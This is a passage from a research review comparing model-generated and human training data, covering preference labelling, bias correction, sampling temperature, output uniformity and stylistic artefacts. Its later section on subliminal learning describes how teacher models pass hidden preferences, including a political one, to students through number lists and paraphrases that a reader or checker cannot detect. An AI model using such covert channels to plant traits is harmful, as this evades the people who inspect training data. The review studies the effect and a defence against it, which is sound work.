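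Mixing two sources of preference labels may dilute the better one, but dilution alone should give results between those of the two sources alone. The sources may instead teach the model conflicting preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a study of how to curate preference data, reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as text format.

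Routing is a more selective approach, in which people label some pairs and a model labels the rest. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, human labels for 10,000 existing pairs would cost $13,000, while Qwen's labels would cost about $100. Having people label a tenth of the pairs and Qwen the rest would cost about $1,400. Choosing that tenth is difficult. If people label the pairs on which the model's votes are split, many of those pairs may be nearly equal in quality, so a human label would add little. People would also never see the pairs on which the model is consistently wrong.

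Human labels can also guide a model's labelling. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a language model with human curation matched the original human labels on 87% of objective pairs and 77% of subjective ones. Retrieving suitable examples for each case raised these figures to 93% and 84%.

Statistical correction uses a few human labels to estimate the model's bias. In Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, the corrected DPO loss is roughly

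corrected loss = loss with AI labels on many pairs − average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label) on a few pairs

The second term requires both kinds of label for the same pairs. If the model consistently favours long responses and people don't, this term captures the difference and the correction removes it. When the human-labelled responses come from a different source, Xia and colleagues also reweight them. Their method beat simple mixing on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, and performed nearly as well as training on all the available clean labels. Where human labels weren't available, they used a model in place of human labellers.

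*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an unbiased correction based on n human labels generally leaves noise proportional to 1/n, however many AI labels a developer adds. The AI labels help more when they agree more closely with the human ones. For a simple average over evenly split labels, the paper's formula implies that with 78% agreement, the highest Lee and colleagues reached on summaries, 100 human labels combined with AI labels give about the same precision as 146 human labels alone. With 90% agreement, they would match about 278.

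Frankel and colleagues therefore accept some bias in exchange for less noise. Ideally, the share of the correction to apply is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the AI labels' bias and S/n is the noise left by a full correction. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, the method applies half of the correction with 100 human labels and 99% of it with 10,000. They report better results than earlier methods when human labels are scarce. One of their largest experiments used UltraFeedback, however, so GPT-4's labels presumably took the place of human ones.

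### What model labels can miss

Models agree with one another more than people do. In *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of a sample of 300 pairs, while language models agreed on more than 90%. Some human disagreement comes from carelessness, and losing it does no harm, but some reflects real differences in what people want, which a model's labels can hide. In Das and colleagues' study, for instance, GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels leaned towards the majority's view.

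Ordinary preference training can amplify a majority view even when the labels come from humans. Suppose 70% of people prefer a direct answer and 30% prefer a gentler one. The reward model learns to score the direct answer 0.85 points higher. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would end up giving the direct one 99.98% of the time. Liu, Shi and Sun also warn that a single reward can systematically favour majority groups.

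Human preference data can record who disagreed. The PRISM dataset has feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries and records their backgrounds, so researchers can study groups separately or train personalised reward models. A model's label doesn't include this information. If a model gives response A a 70% chance of being better than response B, that may reflect the model's own uncertainty rather than a forecast that 30% of people would choose B.

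Human datasets often discard this information too. For each pair in HelpSteer3, Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed most, then removed the pair if even those three differed widely. This filtering partly explains the high agreement they report, a weighted κ of 0.89.

Reward models trained on human preferences can also learn to favour length. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained one on the English part of HelpSteer3. It picked the better response 84.6% of the time when both were short, but only 59.8% when the worse one was long. For a reward model trained on the multilingual part, which a different group of annotators labelled, accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

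Expert judgement is probably harder to replace, though there is little direct evidence. HelpSteer3's annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well models playing specialists would compare with such annotators. Their English reward model scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The same base model scored 66.9% and 64.9% when trained on two datasets that included model-labelled pairs, but only 68.6% when trained on an earlier human dataset. The datasets' prompts and responses also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to expertise alone.

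A benchmark can also fail to measure what experts contribute. A reward model trained only on the programming pairs scored just 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding problems. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because they asked the programmers to consider comments and coding style, while the benchmark measures only whether the code is correct.

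## Do artefacts in generated data cause the deficits?

Suppose a classifier trained on chatbot-written posts does worse than one trained on human posts, and the chatbot's posts are also more formal. Formality may not be the cause, because the generated posts probably also cover fewer topics and have less reliable labels, and either could explain the lower score. To test the effect of formality, researchers would have to change it alone, retrain the classifier and see whether the score changes.

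Researchers can test whether the chatbot's formal style causes the deficit in two ways. They can rewrite its posts informally, keeping the topics and labels the same, and check whether the gap closes. They can also rewrite the human posts formally and check whether performance drops. The two tests can give different results. If two artefacts are each enough to cause the full deficit, removing one of them won't help, even though adding it to clean data would hurt performance.

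Filtering is a weaker test because it usually changes several things at once. If a developer deletes every generated maths solution with a wrong answer, the remaining set is smaller and easier, since generators fail most on hard problems. A fair control would delete the same number of correct solutions to equally hard problems. Correlations, such as those Das and colleagues found between style differences and drops in F1, are weaker still because they involve no intervention.

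### Wrong content

A language model tends to generate text that resembles its training data, and a false statement can resemble that data just as closely as a true one. When the model lacks a fact that the text needs, it still generates something, which may be false.

Chandra and colleagues' maths experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of adding errors. Training on solutions full of invented formulas sharply lowered the student model's accuracy, so bad enough content does cause a deficit. Ordinary mistakes had a much smaller effect. In the same study, training on solutions with wrong final answers instead of right ones changed accuracy on maths and programming by between −6 and +2 points. Das and colleagues' corruption test, in which half the answers were wrong, is closer to the case of invented formulas.

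Removing errors also had an effect in Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue task, where filtering with a perfect checker nearly doubled a student model's accuracy. Together, these experiments show that errors can do harm, but not that they explain a particular gap between generated and human data. In Chandra and colleagues' comparison, even models trained on generated solutions with wrong answers did better than models trained on human solutions.

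Flawed pretraining text can also produce better models than tidy text. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 maths rewrites from each of two small generators, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. All of Qwen 3's rewrites had a separate problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution, yet SmolLM2's text produced the better models. The generators differed in many other ways, so missing solutions could still be harmful, but something else in the data clearly mattered more.

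### Narrowed range

Part of the narrowing comes from a setting called temperature. Before choosing a token, the software can raise every probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

A temperature T of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged, while lower values favour the likely tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, raising each to the power 1/T at T = 0.7 gives 0.482, 0.179 and 0.037. Dividing these by their sum, 0.698, gives the second row of the table. Each later row assumes that a new model learns the previous row's probabilities perfectly and then generates at T = 0.7 again.

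| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Generated at 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| After two rounds | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| After five rounds | 0.98 | 0.02 | Below 0.0001 |

A larger sample slowed the loss of rare outcomes in the earlier frequency-table example, but it would make no difference here because the calculation involves no sampling error. The effect also multiplies within a text, so a passage that contains the third token at three points becomes between six and seven times rarer after a single round.

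Many developers also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest. Kang and colleagues generated their pretraining text at a temperature of 0.7 with p = 0.95. In the example, the probabilities of the first two tokens add up to 0.947, just short of 0.95, so top-p sampling keeps the third. It would discard the third with p = 0.9, which Geng and colleagues used for their paraphrases.

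Sharpening may also be useful, because unlikely tokens are often mistakes. Kang and colleagues found that sharpened rewrites still improved pretraining when mixed with web text. They didn't compare temperatures, so we can't tell whether a higher one would have helped more.

### How uniform are chatbots' answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar chatbots' answers are when a request has no single right answer. The researchers sampled 50 responses from every model to each of 100 such requests, based on real users' messages, with 25 models in the main analysis. They turned the responses into vectors and compared them by cosine similarity, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

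For a single model, the average similarity between responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." If different models give similar responses, combining data from several of them adds less variety than a developer might expect.

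These similarities are hard to interpret without a good baseline. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of randomly paired responses, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. But answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models. They paired responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the team identified the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61.2% for response pairs in general, under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity remains, but it is much smaller than the original baseline suggests.

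The most striking result still holds in a different form. When asked for a metaphor involving time, the 43 models compared time to a river in 90.2% of responses. But people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and neither team knows how often people would make it today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that most of the submissions were machine-written, so they didn't use them as a baseline. Human answers might be nearly as uniform, so without a baseline the uniformity hasn't been shown to be an artefact.

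Changing the prompt can widen the range of outputs somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings of the metaphor request on 15 newer models. With the strongest wording, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Geng and colleagues found that sampling settings affected repeated paraphrasing more than the choice between two prompts did, although alternating prompts produced more distinct sentences than using one throughout.

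### Does a narrow range make training data worse?

None of these three teams trained a student model on the outputs. Liu and Han did train models in their test of random seeds, and they changed very little besides the seeds. Sharing and reusing the seeds removed most of the variety from later models' text. Repetitive training data can therefore cause repetitive output, at least over several rounds of training. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary uniformity in training data makes a model's answers less accurate.

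*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) tests performance more directly, using two generation strategies that control how diverse the training data are. Highly diverse data could improve the fine-tuned model, but data whose distribution had shifted away from the real data made it worse, however diverse they were. When labelled data were scarce and the distribution had not shifted, adding moderately diverse generated data helped. Developers who raise the temperature or ask for unusual examples may therefore make the model worse, because both methods can add variety by moving the data away from the real task.

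In pretraining, the evidence that diversity helps is mostly correlational. Niklaus and colleagues blame Qwen 3's weaker results on its repetitive rewrites, a problem they call "template collapse". SmolLM2's rewrites also varied more in length, from 4 to 4,000 tokens, while Qwen 3's ranged from 100 to 2,600.

The reported rank correlation between rigid formatting and benchmark scores across generators is −0.29, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ranks. The generators also differed in what they had learned. A better test would be to have Qwen rewrite the same pages with twenty differently worded templates, then train one model on that set and another on the single-template set.

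### Fixed style and length

Chatbots learn a recognisable style during fine-tuning and preference training, and a developer who applies one prompt to millions of pages adds a fixed format as well. One way to test whether such artefacts cause the deficits is to have a model reword human content. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma reword human maths and programming solutions, and found that the model's wording improved accuracy in all five comparisons, by 3 to 18 points.

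Length, however, may contribute to the deficits. Mistral learned less from GPT-4's solutions when Ren and colleagues asked for longer, more detailed ones. The added detail also changed the steps in the solutions, so length alone may not explain the result.

Niklaus and colleagues ran a similar test of format in their pretraining runs. They rewrote documents from each of four text collections as tutorials and replaced half of the original text with the rewrites. The table gives average benchmark scores.

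| Source text | Original only | Half replaced by tutorials |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, high educational rating | 11.82 | 14.30 |
| FineWeb, low educational rating | 8.83 | 9.63 |
| DCLM (filtered web pages) | 13.77 | 13.69 |
| Cosmopedia (generated textbooks and stories) | 10.33 | 10.36 |

Only the first gain is large compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of up to about 0.5. Rewriting DCLM and Cosmopedia made almost no difference. If tutorial style helped in general, DCLM should have improved too, and at least one score should have clearly fallen if the style did general harm. The effect of a generator's style therefore seems to depend on the text it replaces. The rewrites also omit details and add made-up ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style.

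Even tutorials based on poor pages can be useful. When the team replaced half of the highly rated FineWeb text with tutorials made from low-rated pages, the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. They conclude that rewriting turns noisy pages into useful training text. But they didn't test a mix of the highly rated text and the original low-rated pages, so some of the gain could come from a wider range of topics.

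The style of generated data is more likely to hurt performance when the test rewards human style. In Ashok and May's question-answering tests, adding a small number of human examples removed much of the deficit, perhaps by showing the models how long an answer should be. But human examples also bring different questions and vocabulary. Shortening the generated answers to the human length and retraining would show how much of the deficit came from length. Das and colleagues did not rewrite the formal social media posts informally and retrain, so it is also unclear how much of that deficit came from style.

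### Missing words and topics

A generator leaves out words it rarely uses, and a prompt can exclude more. Kang and colleagues' prompt for Wikipedia-style rewrites, for example, specifies high-quality English, which discourages foreign words and slang.

To see whether such gaps matter, Kang and colleagues counted unigrams, meaning single tokens without their context, in their training and test sets. They compared the frequencies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

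distance = Σ P_test(token) × log [P_test(token) / P_train(token)]

A token that is equally common in the training and test text adds nothing to the measure. One that makes up 1% of the test text but only 0.1% of the training text adds 0.01 × ln 10, or about 0.023. The measure therefore rises mainly when tokens that are common in the test text are rare or missing in the training text.

Generated text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the raw web pages from Common Crawl. Models also had a high loss on tokens that were common in the test sets but rare in their training data, such as the Danish word "hvor" (where). Both findings are consistent with the idea that missing vocabulary causes the deficit.

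However, mixtures with about 30% rewrites worked better for training than Common Crawl, even though Common Crawl was the closest training set to the test sets. Common Crawl also had gaps. It contained relatively few examples of the token for a full stop followed by a blank line, and the model trained on it had a high loss on that token. Web pages that lose their paragraph breaks during processing could produce this gap without any generated text.

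The result is less surprising given that unigram counts ignore word order. Shuffling all the words on a page leaves its counts unchanged, but a model trained on the shuffled page would learn almost nothing about grammar. Similar unigram counts therefore can't show that a text is good training material.

Kang and colleagues didn't retrain any model with the missing tokens restored, so they have shown only a correlation between rare tokens and high loss. A causal link is plausible, since a model can't learn to predict a token it never sees. But missing a few tokens may hardly affect the average loss, and Kang and colleagues' running average stayed stable despite the peaks. They consider the effect too small to change their main results. Missing topics could matter more than missing words, but counting single tokens is a poor way to detect missing topics.

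### Labels that follow shallow cues

A model that labels data may rely on an easily detected cue, such as length or emotional words. A student model trained on those labels can then learn the cue instead of the quality the label is meant to record.

Researchers could test this by varying the pattern of labelling errors while keeping their number fixed. They would make two copies of a set of careful human labels on pairs of responses. In the first, they would reverse 20% of the labels at random. In the second, they would reverse the same number, but only in pairs where the worse response is longer. If the second copy produced a much worse reward model, the pattern of the errors would be responsible.

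*More is Less*, the study of safety training with DPO, comes close to such a test. The same reward model made every choice, but training was less effective when the responses came from several models, whose styles are easier to tell apart. This is good evidence that an easy cue such as style can cause a deficit, although changing the source of the responses also changed their content.

Xia and colleagues' correction removes any consistent bias in a labelling model, so it doesn't single out length or another cue. Human labels can also be biased, as shown by the length bias of the reward model trained on HelpSteer3's English pairs.

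Model labels may be least reliable where people's tastes differ. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each example. Language models, reward models and LLM judges matched the human ratings less well when responses were of similar quality but annotators disagreed about them. If developers use these models' scores as labels, a student model could learn a taste that many people don't share, but Jiang and colleagues didn't train one to test this.

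### Traits that no reader can see

Generated data can also carry a trait of the generator that is unrelated to the data's content. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers developed the same preference.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. Each teacher wrote 30,000 continuations. The team removed any that weren't correctly formatted numbers, kept 10,000, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. A control student learned from numbers that the model had written without the special instruction. The two students' data differ only because of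 that instruction, so this is a proper causal test.

After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, Qwen 2.5 7B named Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. Other preferences didn't transfer, and Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from the control's, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

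The training also damaged Qwen's ability to give valid answers. When asked for its favourite animal, it gave a valid answer about 99% of the time before the training and in the control, but only about half of the time after training on a biased teacher's numbers.

### How a preference gets into numbers

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, removed the suspected cause, a steering vector, from the teacher. A steering vector is a fixed set of values that pushes a model's behaviour in some direction when added to its internal activations. The team found the vector for a preference by taking the teacher's average activations under the preference instruction and subtracting its average activations under a neutral instruction.

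They then kept the teacher's instruction but removed this one direction from its activations while it wrote the numbers. Students trained on these numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they instead added the direction to a model without the instruction, its numbers did pass the preference on. We lack this kind of evidence for formality or vocabulary, where no one has removed and added a single factor and retrained each time.

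Their explanation also covers why the student usually needs the same base model as the teacher. The vector that produces the teacher's preference has side effects on unrelated output, such as which numbers the teacher picks. A student can imitate those side effects by learning the same vector, and it then acquires the preference too. In another model, the same preference has different side effects. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo 3 7B towards a trait, it got worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written with that trait.

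Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer doesn't strictly require a shared origin. They trained many students with different settings and counted how many preferred the animal more strongly than every control did. The table also gives those students' median increase in the probability of naming the animal.

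| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
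| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models occurs but is usually weak. The models are also small, mostly with 160 million parameters. Longer training strengthened the preference but also made the students worse at modelling language. The control students declined similarly, so the preference didn't cause the decline.

Part of the hidden signal was how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only these frequencies, Pythia models kept 40% to 92% of the transfer and OLMo models kept 5% to 36%. A program that counts numbers might detect such a skew, though no reader would notice it.

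### How fragile is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on the fine-tuning method. LoRA's rank determines how many weights it adds. The share of Qwen's answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% before training to 20.8% at rank 8 and 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, the share fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they tested the student without the system prompt used in training.

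Their title is too strong, because Tang and colleagues did get transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights. But the sensitivity to prompts matters in practice, because a preference that appears only under the prompt used in training could go undetected in a developer's tests or never appear for users.

Ordinary text can also transmit a teacher model's preferences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher with a strong preference for one animal to produce faithful paraphrases of text. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. Checking the content of rewritten documents therefore can't rule out this kind of influence. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new fine-tuning tasks and describes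 a method that identified and prevented it without making the student worse at the task.

Subliminal learning probably does not explain most of the deficits in earlier comparisons. BERT, for example, does worse after training on GPT-3.5's film reviews, but the two models are unrelated, and nobody gave GPT-3.5 a harmful trait to pass on. The risk is greater when developers train a model on its own output or that of a closely related model, which is common in fine-tuning.

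### Which artefacts have been shown to do harm?

| Artefact | Closest causal test | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong content | Adding nonsense to maths solutions | Gross errors cause a deficit; milder ones often cost little |
| Narrowed range | Sharing and reusing random seeds | It causes a loss of variety; an effect on accuracy is less certain |
| Fixed style | Paraphrasing human solutions | Model style helped in maths and programming |
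| Excess length | Asking GPT-4 for more detail | Probably harmful past a certain point |
| Missing vocabulary | None; loss is high on rare tokens | It accompanies a deficit on those tokens |
| Shallow cues in labels | Changing the source of preference pairs | They probably caused a deficit in safety training |
| Hidden traits | Removing a steering vector from the teacher | The trait transfers; harm depends on the trait |

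Style is the artefact hardest to reconcile with the claim that artefacts explain the deficits. Das and colleagues documented it more thoroughly than any other difference, yet the best experiments on it found that the style of generated text helped. But those experiments scored maths and code, where the wording of an answer doesn't count. Classifiers have to recognise how people write, so training them on text in that style could still be harmful.
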